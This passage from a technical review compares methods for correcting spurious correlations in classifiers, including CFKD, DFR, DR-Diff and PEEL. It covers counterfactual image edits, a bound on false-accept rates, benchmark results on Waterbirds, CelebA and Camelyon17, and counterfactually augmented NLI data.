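| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest AGA on every dataset except Camelyon17, where RR-ClArC was ahead. DiffAug helped only on Square and Smiling, and much less than CFKD did, so extra variety alone does not explain the gains.

The 2026 study does not independently confirm the 2025 results. Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender worked on both papers, and CFKD's five scores are identical to the decimal. DFR's scores match only on Square and differ by 4 to 9 points on the other four datasets. These differences nearly cancel, so DFR's mean over the five datasets is 65.6 percent in one study and 65.7 in the other, about 17 points below CFKD's. But from the 2025 study to the 2026 study, CFKD's lead over DFR grows from 1.6 to 6.0 points on CelebA Blond and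 shrinks from 10.6 to 1.2 on Follicles. The uncorrected network's AGA on Follicles also differs, at 65.9 and 72.5 percent.

With only eight images per minority group, a different choice of reweighting set or stopping point could change DFR's result by several points. Bender, Delzer and colleagues overstate the result when they write that CFKD wins by a wide margin on four of the five datasets, since their own figures show only a small lead on CelebA Blond.

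They also write that CFKD generalises evenly across groups, but AGA cannot show this. In the 2026 study, the corrected networks classified 46 to 52 percent of the worst group correctly on Smiling, CelebA Blond and Camelyon17. Their accuracy on the other three groups averaged about 89 percent.

In the 2026 study, Delzer and Bender retrained only the last layer in CFKD, as DFR does, and kept the uncorrected network's features. With these features, CFKD reached an AGA of 94.5 percent on Square, while DFR reached 52.1 percent. DFR's low score therefore reflects its 32-image reweighting set, which the network had already fitted. CFKD trained the same layer on a much larger set of edited images that the network had got wrong. The comparison strongly supports adding examples when groups are tiny, but it is weak evidence against DFR with a good reweighting set.

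Better features narrowed the lead. On Camelyon17, Bender, Delzer and colleagues repeated the test with UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images.

| Network | No correction | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained from scratch | 55.3 | 71.9 | 78.7 |
| UNI, fine-tuned | 67.9 | 68.3 | 70.6 |
| UNI, last layer only | 70.6 | 73.6 | 75.2 |

CFKD outperformed DFR by 6.8 points with the small network and by about 2 points with UNI. The researchers do not report how much the results varied across repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

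CFKD's advantage also depends on the amount of data and the strength of the correlation. CFKD already worked well with 1,000 images. DFR and RR-ClArC failed with few images and improved faster as the dataset grew, but they remained below CFKD. When the correlation became stronger, the accuracy of DFR and RR-ClArC dropped sharply, while CFKD's stayed very stable on Square and fairly stable on the smiling faces.

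### What the oracle contributes

All these comparisons used an oracle as the teacher. Bender, Delzer and colleagues point out that CFKD was at a disadvantage because its competitors received perfect group labels. But the oracle had learned from an extended dataset without the correlation, which none of the competitors could use. Delzer and Bender did not give DFR extra images because they considered it unfair, and the same objection applies to the oracle's training data.

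The 2023 paper calls the oracle unsuitable for real use, because anyone with the extended dataset should simply train on it. The oracle stands in for an expert who can recognise the class in any group. This is a reasonable assumption for a person judging hair colour, but a less certain one for a pathologist judging artificial tissue images, some of which differ almost invisibly from the original.

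CFKD also improved the classifier when the correlation was zero, with no designated confounder to remove. Bender, Delzer and colleagues conclude that the oracle teacher had passed on knowledge about other, unknown confounders. The oracle may also have passed on a better class boundary, learned from its additional data. However, RR-ClArC improved by a similar amount without an oracle after an extensive search over its settings, so some of CFKD's gain could come from further training. Giving every method the oracle's data, or replacing the oracle with human experts at the same correlation of 0.96, would separate these explanations.

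### More than one confounder

According to the 2025 paper, CFKD scales to several confounders because diverse edits would expose one after another. The experiments do not test this, since each of the five datasets has one designated confounder and the paper computes AGA over four groups. The three confounders studied in 2023 appeared in separate versions of the data. CelebA Blond comes closest to a test because gender combines several visible features, such as beards and make-up. CFKD raised AGA by 6.4 points on that dataset. Delzer and Bender repeat the theoretical argument in 2026 but call the effect of several confounders an open question.

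With a second confounder, editing only one may not change the prediction. Suppose the score is 2g + 2w + h, where w is a watermark that also accompanies blond hair. A blond woman with the watermark scores 5. Changing only the face or only the watermark lowers the score to 1, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Changing both lowers it to −3 and produces a false counterfactual in the group where both confounders are reversed, which is the group that most needs examples. The explainer therefore has to make a larger edit, which its sparsity penalty discourages.

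It could also change the face and the hair, which gives a score of −1. The result is a dark-haired man with the watermark. This is a true counterfactual, but it does not belong to a majority group, because the watermark does not match its new label. A version of CFKD that discards true counterfactuals would lose this useful example.

The lock does not solve the problem here, because if the first edit changes the face and the watermark, the second may change only the hair, which leaves the score at 3. With more confounders, the explainer may find nothing, as happened in most of Alavi's runs with eight confounders.

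### Cost and many classes

Unlike DFR, CFKD has to train a diffusion model and a smoothed copy of the classifier, and then run a separate search for every edit. For K edits per image and T steps per edit, SCE needs up to K × T forward and backward passes through the diffusion model, plus as many forward passes to restore pixels. Delzer and Bender made four edits for each of 1,000 training and validation images, which at 100 steps per edit would take up to 400,000 forward and backward passes. CFKD required the most computation of any method in their study, even though they ran only one round.

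Using human teachers adds labour. Judging 4,000 pairs at five seconds each would take about five and a half hours, and the next round would need new judgements. Annotating one known confounder in the same 1,000 images would take a quarter as many decisions. CFKD's advantage over such annotation is that nobody has to know the confounder.

The computation required also makes failures hard to repair. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where CFKD did not raise AGA, Delzer and Bender inspected the edits and found them plausible. Some changed the cells and others mainly the colour. Without expert knowledge, they could not tell which edits were wrong, and a broad search over the explainer's settings required too much computation.

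The number of edits grows quickly with the number of classes. Each search aims at a single target class, so an image has one possible target in a two-class problem and nine in a ten-class problem. Covering every change from one class to another would take two kinds of edit with two classes and 90 with ten. Editing only between the classes most likely to be confused would reduce the number, but could miss a confounder that links two other classes. The published CFKD experiments avoid this problem by using only two classes at a time. For example, the colorectal tissue collection contains nine classes, but Bender, Anders and colleagues used only muscle and the connective tissue around tumours.

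## When added examples help and when they mislead

An edit meant to turn a photograph of a gull over the ocean into one of a waterbird on land can leave the ocean in place, so the picture stays in the majority group. It can also replace the ocean but turn the gull into a sparrow, which produces a false accept. Both errors can arise because the image generator has learned that gulls go with water. It may then put water back into the scene or put a landbird in the forest, so the inherited correlation reaches the training data as an unchanged background or a wrong label.

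An edit that leaves the confounder unchanged weakens the correction, even though the label is still right. If edits reverse the background in a random share f of the training images, the share of images whose background agrees with the label falls from 0.95 to 0.95 − 0.9f. The background becomes uninformative only when f reaches one half. In the additive rule for several confounders, the background's weight falls from 2.94 to 1.54 when the edits reverse 14 percent of the backgrounds, and to 0.25 when they reverse 43 percent.

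### Generators that inherit the correlation

A conditional diffusion model generates an image from noise according to conditions such as a class and a background. Like ERM, its training minimises an average error, in this case the error in predicting the noise added to each training image, so common combinations of conditions influence the model most. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026) argue in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* that such models memorise the correlations between conditions and produce distorted samples for rare combinations. A classifier trained on data with small minority groups most needs added examples of these rare combinations.

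Their remedy, DR-Diff, fine-tunes an existing generator with the weights

w = P(label) / P(label | attribute),

which imitate data where label and attribute are independent. On Waterbirds, 23.2 percent of all training images show waterbirds, but only 1.6 percent of those with land backgrounds do. A waterbird on land therefore gets a weight of 14.7 and a landbird on land 0.78. The generator then learns to predict

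ε̃ = ε̂ + η w (ε − ε̂),

where ε is the true noise, ε̂ is the original generator's estimate and η is a step size. With η = 0.1, this corrects the estimate by 1.47 times its error for a waterbird on land and by 0.08 times its error for a landbird on land.

Sakurai and Yamanishi prove that, with unlimited data, the correction does not increase the error on the independent data as long as η is below 2 divided by the largest weight. For Waterbirds that limit is 0.136, and it shrinks as the rarest combination becomes rarer. They report that DR-Diff matched generators trained from scratch on synthetic data, and that its samples reduced the gaps in classifier error between groups on two real datasets.

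DR-Diff is a reweighting method and has similar limits. It needs an attribute label for every example, and it assumes that every combination can occur in the data. Computing the weight for an empty group would require dividing by zero.

Editing a real photograph avoids part of the problem. Diffusion Driven Balancing, for instance, repaints only the bird and copies the background from the original, so its generator doesn't have to create a rare scene from scratch.

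### A bound on false accepts

Alavi derives a bound on δ, the share of accepted edits that are false accepts. The paper is a single-author preprint. According to its disclosure, AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and text, design the experiments, write the code and interpret the results, and an AI model also reviewed the proofs. Readers can check the bound by hand with a few lines of algebra, but the experiments need independent replication.

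The setting is the linear model behind the additive rule, with two equally common classes and edits applied to every training image. Let p be the probability that the core feature agrees with the label in correct data. False accepts reverse this agreement in a share δ of the images, which lowers the probability to

p_δ = p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ = p − δ(2p − 1).

The core feature's weight is now λ(p_δ), where λ(u) = ln(u/(1 − u)) as before. Let U be the set of uncovered confounders, each of which agrees with the label in training with probability ρ_j. In the worst group all of them point to the wrong class, with a combined weight of

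R_U = Σ_{j∈U} λ(ρ_j).

The model classifies that group correctly only if λ(p_δ) exceeds R_U. The logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the inverse of λ, so the condition is equivalent to p_δ > σ(R_U). Solving for δ gives the limit

δ* = (p − σ(R_U)) / (2p − 1).

The table works this out for p = 0.98. Its last column assumes that only 21 percent of the images show waterbirds.

| Uncovered confounders | R_U | σ(R_U) | δ*, equal classes | δ*, 21% waterbirds |
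|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 | 50% | 20% |
| One with ρ = 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.900 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Two with ρ = 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.988 | no tolerance | no tolerance |

When every confounder is covered, the core feature has no competitor and only has to be right more often than wrong. With one uncovered confounder, about 8 percent false accepts is enough for the confounder to outweigh the core feature. With two, the core feature's weight of 3.89 is too small even if every edit is correct.

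Class imbalance reduces the tolerance because the model starts out biased toward the common class. If a share π of the images shows waterbirds, this bias adds λ(π) to the log-odds of "waterbird", where λ(0.21) = −1.32. The core feature has to outweigh this bias as well as the uncovered confounders, so |λ(π)| appears alongside R_U inside σ.

The reason is clearest when coverage is full and the core feature is almost perfect, because the tolerance then equals the share of the rarer class. At a false-accept rate of 21 percent, as many waterbird pictures are labeled "landbird" as "waterbird", because most of the bad edits come from the larger class.

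### One false accept in noiseless data

A single false accept, meaning an edited image that is kept with the wrong label, can ruin a model that fits noiseless data exactly. For example, suppose the edits vary the background, but every waterbird picture has a watermark and no landbird picture does. One edit then turns a watermarked waterbird into a landbird but keeps the label "waterbird".

Let c be the model's weight on the bird and m its weight on the watermark, with +1 standing for a waterbird or a watermark and −1 for a landbird or no watermark. The model fits the ordinary images if m + c is positive and the false accept if m − c is positive. Both hold only if the watermark has more weight than the bird. The model then misclassifies every genuine landbird with a watermark, because it has the same two values as the false accept but the opposite label. Long training makes this worse by moving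 the model toward the maximum-margin solution, which maximises the smaller of m + c and m − c. In that solution c is zero, so the model ignores the bird.

In a simulation by Alavi with 1,000 examples, worst-group accuracy (WGA) fell to 0 after 873 training steps, when the model fitted the one false accept. A strong enough L2 penalty prevented this collapse, but the same penalty failed with ten false accepts. The theorem also requires an uncovered confounder that never contradicts the label. One genuine picture of an unmarked waterbird would make the bird's weight positive again.

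### False accepts on photographs

Alavi tested the bound on photographs using the version of Waterbirds with a background and a watermark as confounders. He created false accepts by pasting in a bird of the other class without changing the label. The table below gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) in percent, and half of the results include a consistency penalty like CAMEL's.

| False-accept rate | Background covered | Both covered | Background covered, no penalty | Both covered, no penalty |
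|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4 | 98.2 | 93.0 | 98.0 |
| 5% | 63.4 | 96.8 | 69.6 | 97.8 |
| 10% | 45.7 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 96.9 |
| 20% | 16.5 | 78.9 | 42.2 | 86.6 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 78.9 | 19.4 | 79.0 |

When only the background was covered, 5 percent of false accepts led to a 30-point drop. The network had largely stopped using the bird. On test pictures whose bird and background belonged to different classes, the share it classified by the bird fell from 90 to 18 percent.

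The results with both confounders covered overstate the networks' performance, because each group in this test contains both landbirds and waterbirds. A model that calls every bird a landbird therefore scores 78.9 percent on all four groups, and the networks did exactly this at the highest error rates. If the groups were separated by class, as they usually are, the WGA of these networks would be 0.

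The consistency penalty made false accepts more harmful, probably because it trains the network to give the same output for an image before and after the edit. If the edit has replaced the bird, the network learns to ignore the bird.

These results only partly support the bound. Before the experiment, Alavi assumed equal class sizes and predicted tolerances of 10 and 50 percent, which were far too high. Correcting for class imbalance lowers them to about 3 and 21 percent, which fits the table, but Alavi added this correction after seeing the failure. In the four-confounder experiment with cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually, without a threshold.

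Incorrect edits do not always measurably harm a model. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) presents automatically edited pairs of images and captions. Removing the pairs that human annotators had judged incorrect hardly changed how well the trained models matched images with captions on data from other sources. But this test measures overall retrieval performance, so it might miss harm to a group for which a confounder misleads the model.

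### PEEL and its audit

Alavi turns the theory into a procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), which needs no group labels.

1. Propose a list of edit types, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Edit held-out images in each of these ways. A validator, usually another model, rejects results that seem to have changed the core feature.
3. Evaluate how much each edit type changes the classifier's scores on average. Keep the types that change them significantly more than harmless edits such as mirroring or cropping do.
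4. Audit 50 accepted edits of each remaining type. Compute a 95 percent upper confidence limit on the false-accept rate and drop the type if the limit exceeds 15 percent.
5. Learn from the surviving edits by retraining the classifier on edited images, and return to step 2 until no new type survives.

The audit is needed because the evaluation step favours the most damaging edits. In one run on the watermarked Waterbirds images, replacing the background changed the difference between the class scores by 3.0 on average and toggling the watermark changed it by 1.5, while harmless edits changed it by at most 0.9. Pasting in a bird of the other class changed it by 9.4. The audit found that all 50 bird swaps were wrong and dropped this type of edit. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2 to 85.6 percent.

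The audit easily catches bird swaps because they are wrong every time, but it can miss an edit type that is only occasionally wrong. With 50 checks, a type passes with up to three bad edits. Even if all 50 edits are correct, the upper limit on the error rate is 5.8 percent, above the tolerance of about 3 percent for Waterbirds with the watermark uncovered. Getting the limit below 3 percent would take 99 checks without an error. The audit also keeps or drops whole edit types, so occasional bad edits in an accepted type stay in the training data. The experiments used known image contents or a second model instead of a human auditor.

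A search for powerful edits can also produce bad edits that the validator accepts. Alavi trained a network to produce edits that change the classifier's prediction while CLIP, the image-and-caption model, still recognises the original class. On the cats and dogs, the network's edits overwrote most of the image with an almost fixed pattern. CLIP accepted 79 percent of the edits that had destroyed or altered the animal. In the corresponding Waterbirds test, it accepted 92 percent of the edits that had altered the bird. CLIP also relies on the confounders. Without further training, its WGA was only 73.6 percent on the watermarked Waterbirds images, so it may reject a good edit because the new background doesn't match the bird.

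PEEL also computes an upper limit on the error rate for edited data. Leaving out allowances for sampling error, the limit is

e + Γ / (1 − δ̄),

where e is the error rate on ordinary images, Γ is the share of accepted edits that change the prediction, and δ̄ is the audit's upper limit. On fresh Waterbirds images with a background or watermark edit, the limit was between 7.8 and 8.9 percent and the measured error between 1.6 and 1.8 percent. The limit doesn't cover combinations of edits or confounders that no edit varies. It also assumes that the validator does not selectively reject valid edits that change the prediction. In a simulation where the validator rejected 90 percent of those, the limit failed in 98 percent of trials.

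### Exact edits and generated edits

A variant called MD-PEEL ("mistake-driven") generates its own edits. MD-PEEL compares images that the classifier gets wrong or nearly gets wrong with those it classifies most confidently. A vision–language model describes both sets, and a language model turns the differences in context into instructions such as adding or removing a forest. MD-PEEL then either picks a matching edit from a ready-made list of exact ones or has an image generator carry out the instruction.

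The next table gives WGA in percent. Spawrious contains pictures of dogs in different places, and the task is to recognise the breed. It has no exact edits. CelebA has none either, because gender isn't a separate layer of the image.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 32.7 |
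| Group DRO | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| DFR | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |
| PEEL, exact edits | 94.0 | 94.1 | not available | not available | not available |
| MD-PEEL, exact edits | 93.5 | 94.1 | not available | not available | not available |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 46.5 |

With exact edits, both versions beat DFR, by less than 2 points on Waterbirds and by about 7 on UrbanCars. These edits use perfect outlines of the birds and the layers from which the car images were assembled, which ordinary photographs lack. MD-PEEL's result shows that the method can use a model's mistakes to choose from a list of such edits, but not that it can create them.

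Generated edits outperformed ERM on both datasets but trailed DFR by 12 points on Waterbirds and 15 on UrbanCars. Their results on UrbanCars also ranged from 64.8 to 76.8 percent across runs.

The shortfall came more from the editor than from the search for confounders. In a pilot, an editor that could redraw the whole image altered the bird or car in at least 75 percent of its edits. The validator accepted many of these, and the object had changed in 39 to 81 percent of the accepted edits, depending on the dataset. Alavi therefore chose an editor that repaints only the area outside the object. This editor altered the object in at most 0.3 percent of the edited training images.

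Even with the object protected, many edits changed too little. According to detectors trained to recognise the true background, only 14 to 43 percent of accepted edits had changed it. At those rates, by the calculation at the start of this section, a background that agreed with the label 95 percent of the time would still have a weight of 0.25 to 1.54. The true success rate may be somewhat higher, because some instructions, such as adding a sailboat, did not call for a new background. The validator did not catch these failures. In the Waterbirds pilot it confirmed 92.5 percent of the edits, but only 53 percent of the accepted ones showed the intended background. None of the three editors tested could reliably add or remove a watermark.

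Generated edits failed on CelebA. The audit dropped the direct edit of gender because 11 of 33 results seemed to change the hair colour or the person. One run kept only edits involving beards and sports stadiums, and its worst-group accuracy was 35.0 percent, nearly 10 points below ERM. In the other two runs, no edit type passed the audit, so the procedure returned the ERM model. The average of 42.8 percent across the three runs therefore understates how much the edits hurt accuracy in the one run that used them.

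Generated edits did better on Spawrious. In the version that ties each breed mainly to one place, they raised WGA by 18 points, though Group DRO did better. In the version that gives each breed two places, they raised WGA by 12 points and had the highest WGA, but led DFR by only 2.4 points.

### Why revised text can fail to help

Kaushik and colleagues found that revised film reviews helped more than an equal number of ordinary ones. For sentence pairs, however, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding revised pairs improved accuracy on data from other sources, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. The improvement accompanied a greater variety of word sequences, which new ordinary pairs also provide. The revised pairs sometimes made models less robust on deliberately difficult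 examples. If revising a pair takes as long as writing a new one, revisions offer no obvious advantage as training data, though they remain useful for testing.

Kaushik and colleagues measured large gains on revised sentence pairs, but those test pairs came from the same editing process as the training revisions, so the gains are consistent with these findings.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the mixed results to the limited variety of the edits. Features that the editors leave unchanged appear with both labels, which discourages a model from using them. This helps when the features are spurious, but it can also keep the model from learning core features. Suppose workers turn a positive review negative by replacing "brilliant" with "dreadful" but leave "I never looked at my watch" in place. That sentence is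 real evidence of a good film, but it no longer predicts the label in the revised data.

Revisions can also strengthen a spurious correlation. If workers usually create a contradiction by inserting "not", training on their revisions can make the model rely more on "not" as a sign of contradiction.

If narrow edits are the problem, looser edits should generalise better. Results from Howard and colleagues fit this prediction. Training on their automatic revisions worked better than training on human revisions in most tests with reviews from other sources, though not on human-revised test reviews.

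Looser edits still have to vary the right feature. Alavi had a language model rewrite MNLI sentence pairs in 12 ways without changing their labels, for example by adding negation or changing the style. The evaluation used HANS, where the second sentence in each pair reuses words from the first whether or not it follows from it. Training on all 12 kinds of rewrite raised accuracy from 59.0 to 64.7 percent, while training on edits proposed by MD-PEEL gave 62.8. On the pairs where the second sentence does not follow, accuracy rose only from 20.0 to 31.7 percent. The rewrites rarely supplied the missing combination of complete word overlap and a second sentence that does not follow, which appeared in at most 2.1 percent of the accepted ones.
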